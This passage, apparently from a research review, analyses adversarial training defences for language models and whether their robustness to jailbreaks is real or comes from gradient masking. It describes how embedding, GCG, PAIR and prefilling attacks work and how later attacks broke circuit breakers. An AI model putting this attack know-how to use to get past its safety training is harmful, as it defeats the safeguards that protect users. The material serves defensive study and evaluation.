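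Counting passes can exaggerate how much computing time a method saves over R2D2, because a backward pass takes more work than a forward one and nearly all of R2D2's passes are forward. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared R2D2 with its own method, which took over 700 times fewer passes but used about 36 times fewer GPU hours. Xhonneux and colleagues found a bigger difference when they timed a single update of Mistral-7B on one GPU, which took 1,567.8 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with CAT. At those speeds, R2D2's 2,000 updates would take 36 days and CAT's 780 would take 42 minutes.

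Saving compute is a good reason to attack embeddings instead of tokens, but a much weaker reason to stop at ten steps. By the same formula, CAPO with a hundred steps would take 4.7 million passes, 8.5 times as many as it takes now but still 35 times fewer than R2D2. Neither method trains against anything close to the strongest attack of its kind. R2D2's inner attack is short too, since a full GCG attack takes hundreds of thousands of model evaluations.

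### Attacks on hidden layers

Latent adversarial training moves the attack from the embeddings to the hidden layers. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used an untargeted version, which maximises the loss on the desired answer. Many hidden states correspond to no input, and the researchers hoped searching this larger space would reveal failures that are hard to trigger through the input. They said explicitly that they were not defending against attackers with access to the hidden layers. Similarly, the threat to a model trained with CAT is mostly people typing text, rather than attackers with access to its embeddings.

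Sheshadri and colleagues made the attack targeted. In their jailbreak experiments with Llama-2 they perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, each with its own limit on the length of the change, and only at the positions of the prompt's tokens. In the notation used for CAT, with δ now standing for changes to the hidden layers, the attack minimises

$$-\log f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x,\delta)\;-\;\log\big(1-f_\theta(y\mid x,\delta)\big)$$

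so it pushes towards the harmful answer and away from the refusal. CAT's inner attack only does the first. The model then trains on the same loss with the two answers swapped, along with a loss on ordinary conversations. The strongest version combines this with an embedding attack.

The second term also differs from CAT's away loss. When a model gives an answer a probability of 0.7%, −log(1 − 0.007) is only about 0.007, so lowering the probability further barely reduces the loss, and no cut-off is needed. Xhonneux and colleagues tried this form in their method and couldn't find a model that was both robust and reasonably useful. Sheshadri and colleagues made it work, though with a different attack and different data.

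Sheshadri and colleagues say that the inner attack uses PGD but don't give the number of steps, which can be roughly estimated from their compute figures. Training with the attack took nine times as many passes as the same refusal training without it. Counting passes as Xhonneux and colleagues do gives at least 16 steps per harmful prompt, or at least eight if each of the attack's two terms needs its own pass. Any ordinary conversations in the training mix would raise the estimate. The inner attack is therefore probably at least about as long as CAT's, but nothing suggests that it runs for hundreds of steps.

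### What the in-context learning theory proves

Training on shifted embeddings helps against text that the shifts don't cover. To explain why, Fu and Wang replaced the language model with a linear transformer, which is simple enough to analyse and learns linear regression from examples in its prompt. The prompt contains N pairs of an input xᵢ and an answer yᵢ = w·xᵢ, followed by a query input whose answer the model must predict. The weights w are new for each prompt. An embedding matrix W first maps each input to an embedding. During training, an attacker can shift the embedding of every example by up to ε. At test time, the attacker instead shifts the raw inputs of the last M examples by up to ρ, to represent an adversarial suffix.

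For the trained model they prove an upper bound on the expected error R under the test attack:

$$R \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right) + O(1)$$

The σᵢ are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. The training radius ε appears only in the denominator, so the bound decreases as ε increases. Fu and Wang conclude that this explains why training in embedding space protects against attacks in input space.

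That conclusion seems too strong. The singular values belong to a matrix learned during training, so they may change with ε, and the bound falls only if they don't change enough to offset the change in ε. If every σᵢ equals σ, the fraction depends on ε only through ε/σ. Doubling both leaves the fraction unchanged, so the radius matters only relative to the size of the embeddings.

The constant term, which in the proof is the average of the squared true answer, is a more serious limitation. A model that ignores its prompt and always predicts zero has an error of half this constant, because the definition of R includes a factor of one half, and no attack can change that error. The bound therefore can never show that the trained model does better than one that ignores the prompt. As ε grows without limit, the trained model's predictions shrink towards zero, which is the regression counterpart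 of a chatbot that refuses everything.

For false robustness, what matters most is the inner problem. The theory starts from the exact maximum over all allowed shifts. Because that is hard to analyse, Fu and Wang replace it with a formula that is always at least as large, and they study the model that minimises this formula. Write L(δ_k) for the loss that a k-step attack finds and L̃ for their formula, both averaged over the training prompts:

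$$L(\delta_k)\;\le\;\max_{\delta} L(\delta)\;\le\;\tilde{L}$$

Real training lowers the left-hand side, while the theory describes a model that lowers the right-hand side. A model with a low L̃ is robust to shifts within the radius, so a degenerate minimum can't occur in the theory. This simplification is reasonable for the question Fu and Wang asked, but their result doesn't show how many PGD steps are enough. Their experiments on real language models used ten steps, starting from the unshifted embeddings, at a radius of 0.05.

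ER-CAT, a practical method based on the bound, adds a penalty when the singular values of the embedding matrix are very unequal. On Vicuna, it raised the win rate on ordinary requests from CAT's 36.66% to 65.13%, while GCG's success rate rose from 12.6% to 16.4%. But ER-CAT also gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for CAT, and a lower weight could produce the same trade-off by itself. Varying the strength of the penalty from 0.2 to 1.0 also had no consistent effect, so these experiments are weak evidence for the theory.

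### The degenerate minimum for a targeted attack

The inequality that allowed image classifiers to fake robustness carries over to CAT with little change. Let δ_k(θ) be the shift that the inner attack reaches in k steps, S the set of allowed shifts and H the set of all harmful answers to the prompt, including the target ŷ. Then

$$f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta_k(\theta))\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in S} f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in S} P_\theta(H\mid x+\delta)$$

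Training sees only the quantity on the left. The degenerate minimum is a set of weights θ* for which

$$f_\theta^*(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta_k(\theta^*))\;\ll\;\max_{\delta\in S} f_\theta^*(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)$$

where f_θ* is the model with those weights. The target is unlikely at the point the attack reaches but likely somewhere else within the radius. For example, a model might give the target a probability of 0.5% at δ_k and 60% at some other allowed shift. If it also refuses reliably at δ_k, both adversarial losses are below their cut-offs, exactly as they would be for a model that gave the target 0.5% or less everywhere. The utility loss doesn't help to tell the two apart, because CAT computes it on ordinary requests with no shift at all.

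Several features of the algorithms allow such a solution. The points below are inferences from how the algorithms work, and they don't show that training finds one.

A model trained against a ten-step attack could become robust only as far out as ten steps can reach and remain vulnerable beyond that. Its gradients would still be informative, so an attack with more or larger steps would succeed. The model could also learn to misdirect the attack, which would be closer to the masking in image classifiers. This is easier when the attack always starts from the unshifted embeddings, as Fu and Wang's does, because each prompt then produces only one path for a given set of weights. Random starts would produce many.

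The fixed radius seems a smaller concern, by analogy with images. A one-step attack can skip over weak points inside the radius, but an attack that takes ten small steps passes through the intermediate distances and can stop at a weak point on the way. However, training computes losses only at the attack's endpoint, so if most attacks end at the edge of the region, the model gets little direct training on smaller shifts.

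The second gap in the inequality, between the target answer and all harmful answers, comes from using a single target string. If the target begins with "Sure, here is", a model could make that answer unlikely for every allowed shift and still give the same instructions after a different opening. This is not gradient masking, because the attack's gradients would correctly show that the target is out of reach. More steps towards the same target wouldn't reveal the problem, but an attack on another target might. CAPO may be more prone to this problem than CAT, because its loss depends only on how the refusal's likelihood compares with the target's. Both can become less likely together without changing the loss, while the probability moves to answers that the loss doesn't include.

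## Can a language model hide its gradients?

In two cases from 2024, attacks on language models failed even though the models were not robust. Neither case shows that training on few-step embedding attacks causes masking. Some of the models in the first case were trained on such attacks, but their masking came from another part of the training method. The defence in the second case doesn't train on attacks.

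### Extreme confidence in text classifiers

In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) studied language models that sort short texts into classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. They used standard attacks, including TextFooler, which replaces words, and DeepWordBug, which alters individual characters. TextFooler first ranks the words by how much each one influences the model's output, then uses this ranking in place of a gradient to choose which words to replace.

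Extreme confidence disrupts this ranking. Suppose a classifier's raw output for the right class is 4 higher than for the wrong one, which gives the right class a probability of 0.982. Deleting one word lowers the margin to 3 and the probability to 0.953. Deleting a different word instead lowers them to 1 and 0.731, so the attack should change that word first. Multiplying both outputs by 100 makes the margins 400, 300 and 100, and 32-bit arithmetic then rounds all three probabilities to exactly 1, so neither word appears to have any influence.

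Here, a probability near 1 rounds to 1 at a margin of about 17, much smaller than the margin of about 104 at which the gradient vanished in the earlier two-class example.

Extreme underconfidence has a milder effect. Raina and colleagues made one two-class model so underconfident that the average probability of its predicted class was 50.00007%. Only about a dozen 32-bit floating-point numbers lie between that and 50%, so an attack that uses these probabilities can still compare words, but only coarsely.

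To check that confidence affects the search, they compared an ordinary model's word rankings with the same model's rankings after enlarging its outputs. The two models make the same decision on every text, but the average rank correlation was only 0.29 for TextFooler and 0.28 for another word-level attack.

### Rescaling the temperature

An attacker can undo the gradient masking by dividing the model's raw outputs by a temperature T. Raina and colleagues chose the T that maximized the probability of the correct labels on a set of held-out texts, which brings the model's confidence back to a sensible range. They attacked the rescaled model and then tested the altered texts on the original. Dividing by T doesn't change which output is largest, so both models misclassify the same texts.

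The table gives accuracy on film reviews under attack. "Normalised updates" means training rescales the gradient for the weights to the same length at every update.

| Model | TextFooler, before rescaling | TextFooler, after | DeepWordBug, before rescaling | DeepWordBug, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.82% | 17.80% | 20.11% | 20.05% |
| The same model, outputs enlarged | 54.35% | 17.82% | 65.60% | 21.64% |
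| Ordinary training, normalised updates | 47.22% | 18.79% | 59.10% | 21.11% |
| PGD training on embeddings | 19.92% | 19.90% | 26.05% | 26.10% |
| PGD training on embeddings, normalised updates | 58.02% | 17.73% | 67.02% | 25.74% |
| DDi training on embeddings | 56.54% | 18.36% | 66.73% | 22.89% |

The PGD models were trained against a five-step embedding attack. DDi (Danskin's Descent Direction) runs a three-step embedding attack from several starting points and combines the resulting gradients into one normalised weight update. The DDi models looked about three times as robust as ordinarily trained models before rescaling, but almost all of that gain disappeared afterwards.

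The masking in these models came from the normalised updates. Even ordinary training produced false robustness when it used them, while PGD training without them gave a small improvement under DeepWordBug that remained after rescaling. When Raina and colleagues removed the normalisation from DDi, the model's average confidence on altered texts fell from 99.91% to 86.16%, about the same as for an ordinary model.

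They don't explain why normalisation has this effect, but a likely reason is that it scales up small gradients. A batch of texts that the model already classifies correctly and confidently produces a small gradient, which would normally change the weights very little. With normalisation, that batch changes them as much as one full of mistakes, so training keeps pushing the outputs apart long after the answers are right.

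One of their experiments varied the length of the inner attack. They trained DDi models with three, five and seven steps, using three starting points each time. Accuracy under DeepWordBug was 66.73%, 61.73% and 44.50% before rescaling, and 22.89%, 32.90% and 30.93% after. The illusory part therefore shrank from about 44 points to 14 as the inner attack got longer, while the real part grew and then levelled off. One would expect this pattern if weak inner attacks encouraged masking. But the results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of almost 16 points for seven steps before rescaling, and all these models used normalised updates. A longer inner attack may simply have kept the model's confidence lower.

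Rescaling can fail if the search for the temperature T gets stuck. This happened with the underconfident model, whose average confidence stayed at 50.00004%. Its accuracy under DeepWordBug was 31.52%, compared with 20.11% for the ordinary model. Choosing T to minimise accuracy under attack on held-out texts, instead of to fit the labels, lowered the accuracy to 21.98%. This takes much longer because every candidate temperature requires a new attack, so Raina and colleagues recommend fitting T to the labels as a minimum for every test.

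Attacks transferred from another model were a poor substitute for rescaling. With DeepWordBug, attacking the DDi model directly left its accuracy at 66.73%, while texts altered to fool an ordinary model lowered it to 48.53%. An attack that works better without access to the target is a familiar sign of masking. Rescaling lowered accuracy to 22.89%, so a tester who relied on transfer would have noticed a problem but still overestimated the model's robustness by a factor of two.

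### Temperature during training

Raina and colleagues also tried to use temperature as a real defence, by dividing the outputs by 200 during training. As in defensive distillation, the model learns larger raw outputs to compensate. With the temperature back at 1, its accuracy under DeepWordBug was 67.20%, compared with 21.11% for a model trained at a temperature of 1 and properly rescaled. Rescaling reduced the 67.20% to 35.18%, so roughly 14 of the 46 points gained remained. Training at the high temperature lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by one point. It also raised the PGD-trained model's rescaled accuracy under DeepWordBug from 25.74% to 31.77%.

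Raina and colleagues suggest that high temperature helps because larger gaps between the raw outputs put the text further from the boundary between classes. This explanation is incomplete, because multiplying all the outputs by 200 would also widen the gaps without making any text harder to alter. Any robustness gained from high temperature must come from other changes in what the model learns, which they leave to future work. Some masking may also remain, since these figures use the simpler way of choosing T.

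The benefit also depends on the data. On AGNews, a dataset of news articles in four classes, training at a temperature of 20 lowered accuracy under all four attacks, for example from 29.46% to 23.50% under TextFooler. With about a tenth of the training articles, the same temperature raised accuracy under three of the attacks and barely changed it under the fourth.

### Would overconfidence protect a chat model?

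These experiments used classifiers, and the result probably doesn't carry over to the usual attacks on chat models. An attack that tries to lower the probability of a classifier's right answer gets a gradient close to zero from an overconfident model, as in the earlier two-class example. A jailbreak such as GCG or an embedding attack instead tries to raise the probability p of a target answer. If the model could only choose between the target and a refusal, with raw outputs z, the gradient would be

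$$\nabla \log p_{\text{target}} = (1-p_{\text{target}})\cdot\nabla\,(z_{\text{target}}-z_{\text{refusal}})$$

When the target is extremely unlikely, the factor in front is almost 1. A model that is certain to refuse therefore still gives the attack a usable gradient, as long as the software computes the logarithm directly from the raw outputs, as standard libraries do. Extreme confidence could mislead attacks that use only rounded probabilities, but a chat model would need another way to hide its gradients from an attacker who has the weights.

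### Circuit breakers

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) proposed a defence that aims to disrupt the states in a model's hidden layers that produce harmful text, however the attacker induced them. They presented it as an alternative to adversarial training, which they criticised for failing to generalise to new attacks.

Training starts with a frozen copy of the original model. Write h₀(x) for its hidden state on a text x and h(x) for that of the model in training. On harmful texts x_s and ordinary texts x_r, the losses are

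$$L_s = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h(x_s),\,h_0(x_s))\big), \qquad L_r = \lVert h(x_r)-h_0(x_r)\rVert_2$$

The first loss makes the hidden state on harmful text orthogonal to the original, which should leave it of little use for continuing that text. The second loss keeps the hidden state on ordinary text unchanged. Zou and colleagues applied the harmful-text loss to layers 10 and 20, and training took 150 updates and 20 minutes on one GPU. This training has no inner attack that the model could learn to weaken, so the degenerate minimum of adversarial training can't arise, though a defence can still obstruct gradients by accident.

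Zou and colleagues tested the defence with ten kinds of input, including plain harmful requests. The average attack success rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for a Mistral model and from 38.1% to 3.8% for a Llama 3 model. One of the ten was an embedding attack that adds a block of adjustable vectors to the prompt, with no limit on how far they can move.

The results of that attack were surprising, because an attack with no limit should always succeed against an image classifier. A language model could in principle resist one, since no prompt can extract an answer the model has lost the ability to give. But a month later, other researchers repeated the test with a different optimiser and starting point and got many more harmful answers. When they then sampled several answers for each request, the success rate reached 100%.

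| Embedding attack | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack, no circuit breakers | 92.1% | 80.4% |
| Original attack, circuit breakers | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimiser and starting point, circuit breakers | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with several answers per request | 100% | 100% |

### Masked gradients or a badly tuned attack?

The original attack used plain gradient descent, which moves each entry of a vector by the step size times the gradient. The new attack used only the gradient's sign, so each step moves an entry by the full step size. With a step size of 0.001 and a gradient entry of 0.1, 500 plain steps move the entry by 0.05. If a defence shrinks the gradient entry to 0.001, the same 500 steps move it by only 0.0005. Signed steps would move it by 0.5 in both cases. So if circuit breakers make gradients smaller but don't change their signs, they would stop the first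 attack and hardly affect the second.

Zou and colleagues noticed that hidden vectors often become much longer once the circuit breaker takes effect. Language models typically rescale hidden vectors to a standard length as they enter each layer, so a change of a given size to a longer vector has less effect on later layers. That could shrink the gradient, but we would have to measure the gradients with and without the defence to know whether it does.

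Signed steps also work better on models with no special defence. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, broke an ordinary Llama 2 chat model with signed steps in 8.8 passes on average, and found that attacks without the sign took about ten times as many iterations. In a later comparison of five optimisers, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, found signed steps the most stable. So Zou and colleagues used a comparatively weak optimiser, but it still broke their undefended models 92.1% and 80.4% of the time. Poor tuning alone therefore doesn't explain why it failed once they added circuit breakers.

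The new attack changed both the optimiser and the starting point, so its result can't separate their effects. The original attack started from the embeddings of a row of identical letters, and the new one started from a sentence that encouraged the model to comply. The gradients around the row of letters may have been uninformative, which would be masking, or the sentence may have started the attack closer to success. Running each optimiser from each starting point would show how much each change contributed.

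Either way, the new attack still followed the defended model's own gradients. Unlike the attacks on thermometer encoding, it didn't need a smoother replacement for part of the network. So the gradients can't have been useless everywhere, and any masking probably affected only their size or only some regions of the embedding space.

### Was the attack aiming at the right target?

The attack may also have reached its target without getting a harmful answer, because it optimises only for an agreeable opening and circuit breakers are meant to interrupt what follows. Zou and colleagues tested this with a prefilling attack, which writes a similar opening into the model's answer and lets the model continue. Prefilling succeeded 95.0% of the time on the undefended Mistral model but only 4.9% of the time with circuit breakers. On Llama 3, the success rate fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. An embedding attack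 with perfect gradients could therefore make the opening almost certain and still not get a harmful answer.

In the same paper, Zou and colleagues also left the model unchanged and trained a small classifier to monitor its hidden states and stop the answer when they looked harmful. The attacker didn't know about the classifier, so the classifier had no effect on the attack's gradients. On Mistral, the embedding attack's success rate still fell from 92.1% to 13.0%, slightly below the 15.7% with circuit breakers. A success rate that low is therefore possible without gradient masking.

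I find this explanation at least as plausible as shrunken gradients, and the attack's settings give it some support. Nafis reports in *Accumulating attacks against circuit breaker* that the original attack stopped once its loss fell to 0.05, when the target opening was already very likely. If most of the failed attacks stopped for that reason, the optimiser worked and the objective was at fault. If they ran out of steps while the loss was still high, small or misleading gradients would be the better explanation.

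Sampling several answers helps an attack with a poor objective, because some of the answers may be harmful even if the most likely one isn't. It also helps against models without circuit breakers. *Soft Prompt Threats* raised the success rate on an ordinary Llama 2 model from 68.5% to 100% by prompting it repeatedly during the attack. The last jump in the re-evaluation, from just over half to 100%, is therefore poor evidence of masking. It still matters for security, since a real attacker can ask more than once.

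Sampling makes the scoring less reliable. If an automatic judge wrongly flagged 5% of harmless answers, independently of each other, it would flag at least one of 20 harmless answers 64% of the time. Nafis repeated both attacks on the Mistral model, allowing 20 answers per prompt in the stronger one, and measured success rates of 18.3% and 52.8%. Hand checks showed that the judge was wrong on 3 of 50 prompts for the original attack and 40 of 250 for the stronger one. The stronger attack also ran for twice as many steps and had a much lower stopping threshold, so this small re-run also can't show how much each change contributed. It supports the conclusion that the first test was too weak, but it doesn't reproduce the 100% success rate.

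In their original paper, Zou and colleagues called the embedding attack "unrealistically strong", which is fair for a chatbot that accepts only text. But anyone who downloads a model's weights can change its embeddings, and the circuit-breaker model Nafis tested was available for download. Zou and colleagues also presented embedding attacks as a proxy for the worst an attacker could do, and counted their low success rates as evidence for circuit breakers, so the successful embedding attack has to count against them. Attackers later got past circuit breakers with ordinary text as well.

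## Do few-step embedding attacks train real robustness?

Models trained with CAT or CAPO resist many text attacks much better than the models they started from. Xhonneux and colleagues tested five chat models on 40 harmful requests from HarmBench, using four attacks, of which only GCG uses gradients. AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly, based on the target model's answers. The in-context attack puts 64 examples of compliant answers before the request.

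| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | In-context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, original | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 42% |
| Gemma, CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemma, CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Phi-3-Mini, original | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 85% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 0% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17.5% |
| Mistral, original | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% |
| Mistral, CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 0% |
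| Zephyr, original | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 97.5% |
| Zephyr, CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Zephyr, R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 42.5% |
| Llama 2, original | 42.5% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2, CAT | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(The paper's own table labels the trained Zephyr model CAPO, but its text discusses the model as CAT and gives CAPO settings only for Gemma and Phi-3-Mini. The text also puts PAIR's success against R2D2 at 40%, not 60%.)

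PAIR and the in-context attack use only the model's written answers, so masked gradients can't affect them. Gradient masking therefore can't explain the fall in Zephyr's attack success rate from 87.5% to 10% under PAIR, or the falls to zero under the in-context attack. At least part of the resistance to text attacks that CAT produces is real.

Xhonneux and colleagues also ran a "simple adaptive attack", which puts the request into a long handwritten prompt and improves a suffix by random search. It succeeded on every request against the original Phi-3-Mini and on none after training with CAT or CAPO. It also failed against the CAT version of Zephyr on all 39 requests for which the attack finished. But they ran it with its designers' published commands, so nobody had adapted it to CAT.

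PAIR still worked against two of the CAT models, with success rates of 40% on Phi-3-Mini and 77.5% on Mistral. GCG, which uses gradients, reached only 17.5% on Mistral. In an image classifier, such a large advantage for a gradient-free attack would be a warning sign of gradient masking. The gap is harder to interpret here because GCG only adds a suffix, while PAIR can reword the whole prompt. PAIR had also done better than GCG on the original versions of both models.

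Wording may explain some of the gap. The HarmBench requests used in training are mostly commands, such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions". Xhonneux and colleagues noticed while chatting with their models and R2D2 that the models refused commands but accepted the same requests when they began with "Could you please". This happened with harmless requests too. The CAT version of Phi-3-Mini answered 65% of 40 harmless commands such as "Tell me a story", and R2D2 answered 42.5%, though most of the other trained models answered nearly all.

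A model that has partly learned to refuse commands would resist GCG, which leaves the request's wording unchanged, better than PAIR, which rewrites it. But this can't fully explain the difference, because polite versions of the harmful requests, with no attack added, succeeded 15% of the time on the CAT version of Mistral, far less often than PAIR.

These percentages are also rough, because each request counts for 2.5 points. Zero successes in 40 is compatible with a true success rate of almost 9%. GCG results also depend on the implementation. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a paper on a toolbox for testing language models, reports that fixing details of how GCG handles tokens made it significantly more successful against Llama 2. The drop from 42.5% to 5% on that model is too large to be noise, but a better implementation might have produced more than two successes.

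### One step, ten steps or none

Xhonneux and colleagues retrained Gemma using two variants of CAPO, one with a one-step inner attack and one with no attack. The table compares the two resulting models with the original Gemma and with Gemma trained using ordinary CAPO. MMLU tests general knowledge, and ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions.

| Training | GCG success | Requests out of 40 | Change in MMLU | Change in ARC-Challenge |
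|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 28 | | |
| CAPO without an attack | 67.5% | 27 | −0.1 | +10.7 |
| CAPO, one step | 7.5% | 3 | −2.5 | −5.0 |
| CAPO, ten steps | 17.5% | 7 | −1.4 | −4.4 |

Training on the same requests and refusals without an attack barely changed GCG's success rate, including on Phi-3-Mini, where it rose from 25% to 27.5%. So the improvement comes from the shifted embeddings, not from extra training on refusals.

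This result also counts against the possibility that the models only learned to refuse inputs whose embeddings match no real token. That shortcut would stop embedding attacks but wouldn't help against GCG, whose suffixes consist of real tokens. Since GCG's success rate fell so far, the models must have learned something more useful.

The experiment doesn't show whether the shifts have to be adversarial. Testing that would require training a model on random shifts of the same length. If random shifts worked equally well, the quality of the inner attack would hardly matter.

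GCG succeeded on three of 40 requests against the one-step model and seven of 40 against the ten-step model, which is too small a difference to establish that the one-step model is more robust. If the two sets of results were independent, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 31% of the time (Fisher's exact test). Both models faced the same requests, so a paired test would be more sensitive. But even if all three requests that succeeded against the one-step model also succeeded against the ten-step model, the case most favorable to a real difference, the p-value would be 0.125.

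There is also a reason why one step might really do as well as ten. For the one-step attack, Xhonneux and colleagues set the step size to the full radius, so the attack goes straight to the edge of the allowed region. The ten-step attack uses signed steps of 0.001, and a Gemma embedding has 2,048 entries, so ten steps cover at most

$$10 \times 0.001 \times \sqrt{2048} \approx 0.45$$

The radius is a tenth of the average embedding length. If that average is above about 4.5, the ten-step attack never reaches that radius, and one-step training uses larger shifts. That would fit the table, where the one-step model is less vulnerable to GCG but also loses more on the benchmarks.

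In image classifiers, catastrophic overfitting occurs in one-step training, and the one-step result doesn't rule it out here. Running an embedding attack with many steps inside the training radius would detect it. Xhonneux and colleagues tested the one-step model only with GCG because attacks take a lot of compute, although a long embedding attack takes far less than GCG.

Their training may have been too short for a collapse. CAPO makes 360 weight updates, while the image classifier that Teymourian and colleagues tracked batch by batch began to collapse after almost 3,800. One-step training on images usually works at first, so a short run could stop while the gradients are still informative. If so, the favourable result might not hold in a longer run.

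### Does the unlimited attack rule out masking?

Xhonneux and colleagues address gradient masking in a short appendix. They ran an embedding attack with no limit on how far the embeddings could move, and the loss on the target answer converged to zero for every model. They concluded that "gradient obfuscation is not an issue during attack optimization".

This does rule out the crudest kind of masking. If the gradients around the prompt had all rounded to zero, as they did with defensive distillation, a gradient attack starting there could not have moved. The attack also reached its target without replacing any part of the network with a smoother version.

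A model at a degenerate minimum could easily pass this test, though. PGD with no limit would certainly break the image classifiers that collapsed during FGSM training, and a CAT model could resist the ten-step attack used in training but fail against a longer one. The unlimited attack shows that some gradient attack succeeds, but it provides little evidence about whether the inner attack was strong enough.

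Schwinn and colleagues left the limit out of their embedding attacks because they wanted to find the worst output a model could produce. Detecting masking inside the training radius instead requires an attack that stays within that radius and searches it thoroughly.

The same appendix does include attacks that stay within the training radius, and the trained models resisted them better than the originals did. The comparison favoured the originals, because the attack could move their embeddings by only 0.05 of the average length and the trained models' embeddings by at least that much. But neither the appendix's text nor the figure's caption specifies the number of steps, their size or whether the attack restarted from different points. If the attack took ten steps from the original prompt, it repeated the training attack, and a model at a degenerate minimum would have done just as well. The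 curves would be good evidence of real robustness if the attack took hundreds of steps and the loss levelled off well before the end.

The appendix reports the loss but not how far the unlimited attack moved the embeddings, which would also be useful to know. If the unlimited attack made the target answer likely while every embedding was still within the training radius, the limited attack must have missed a harmful shift that was available to it. That would demonstrate masking, or at least a poor search.

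Embedding attacks with no size limit don't necessarily change the embeddings much. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), which proposes a different defence, reports that such attacks "essentially always succeed against all methods" it compared. In the successful attacks it examined, the altered embeddings had almost the same length and direction as the originals, with cosine similarities very close to 1. A shift a tenth as long as the embedding and at right angles to it gives a cosine of 0.995. The successful shifts may therefore have been no larger than those CAT allows in training, though the experiment doesn't show whether the same would be true for a CAT model.

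*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* limited how many entries of each embedding the attacker could change, and set every gradient entry below a threshold to zero, so that its attacks would sometimes fail. But a defence that made all its gradients smaller would push more entries below the threshold and look more robust, even if it were just as easy to fool.

### A correlation across four models

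Xhonneux and colleagues also compared the losses that embedding attacks and GCG reached on the same models. The correlation was 0.99 (p = 0.0075), so they suggest that embedding attacks could replace GCG in robustness tests while using less compute.

The two figures reveal how many models were involved. The usual test of a correlation r across n points computes

$$t = \frac{r\sqrt{n-2}}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

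and for n = 4 the two-sided p-value works out to exactly 1 − |r|. A correlation of 0.9925, which rounds to 0.99, gives 0.0075. With three points, a correlation that rounds to 0.99 would have a p-value of at least 0.06, and with five it would be about 0.002 or lower. The result therefore seems to rest on four models, all of them versions of Gemma trained with CAPO.

With only four models, one extreme model can produce a correlation this high. In a related experiment with seven versions of Gemma, some models were very robust but had no useful abilities left. The appendix describes one setting with a GCG loss of about 14.9 and an MMLU score of 0. A model like that would probably give any target answer a low probability under any attack. If one of the four was like this, the correlation mostly shows that a model without useful abilities is hard to jailbreak.

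The other difficulty would remain even with a hundred models. Embedding attacks and GCG both follow the gradients of the model they attack, so gradients that mislead one attack may also mislead the other. Both losses would then be high and still correlated. GCG is less affected by misleading gradients, though, because it uses gradients only to shortlist candidate tokens.

Comparing GCG with random search can help show whether gradients still help GCG. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, did this for language models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. They trained some with CAT, using ten PGD steps, and others with their own method, which attacks a hidden layer. GCG and random search could each add ten tokens to the end of a review. GCG tried 128 candidates in each of ten rounds, while random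 search tried up to 500 completely new suffixes.

| Model | CAT, random tokens | CAT, GCG | New method, random tokens | New method, GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 1% | 8% | 5% | 15% |
| Qwen 2.5 (3B) | 3% | 35% | 38% | 26% |
| Pythia (1.4B) | 4% | 19% | 14% | 33% |

GCG did better than random tokens on all three CAT models, which suggests that their gradients were still at least somewhat informative after training. But GCG also tries more candidates and improves its best suffix one token at a time, while the random attack starts again with each attempt, so the gradients may not explain all of the difference. A fairer test would compare GCG with a version that draws its shortlists at random.

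The Qwen model trained with the new method shows the opposite pattern. Random tokens fooled it on 38% of the reviews and GCG on only 26%, so there must have been adversarial suffixes that GCG failed to find. On the undefended Qwen model, the two attacks were about equal, at 98% and 99%. He and colleagues suggest that random suffixes push the model towards calling negative reviews positive, a bias that GCG doesn't fully expose. That would explain why the suffixes exist but not why the gradients didn't lead GCG to them. Gradient masking is one possible reason, but GCG may also have had too few rounds, since it ran for only ten and changed one token in each.

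### Weaker inner attacks with the same number of steps

The new method also provides the clearest experiment on what happens when the inner attack gets worse. He and colleagues wanted to save computation, since eight PGD steps account for about two thirds of the work in this kind of training. They removed some neurons from a copy of the model, ran the inner attack on this smaller copy, and used the resulting perturbation to train the full model. They kept the number of steps at eight, so only the quality of the attack's direction changed.

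To decide which neurons to keep, they scored each one by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, then adding up the absolute values over a small set of examples. This favours neurons that are active and also affect the loss. They then attacked the full model with GCG. For Pythia on film reviews, the results were:

| Neurons removed from the copy | How He and colleagues chose them | GCG success on the full model |
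|---|---|---|
| None | | 26% |
| 25% | Lowest scores | 33% |
| 25% | At random | 95% |
| 50% | Lowest scores | 89% |
| 75% | Lowest scores | 95% |

GCG succeeded 97% of the time on the undefended model, so training with the worst of these inner attacks achieved almost nothing. Accuracy on unaltered reviews did not reveal this, because it stayed high throughout. Eight steps were enough only when they followed a good approximation of the model's gradient. This fits what happened to thermometer encoding in image classification.

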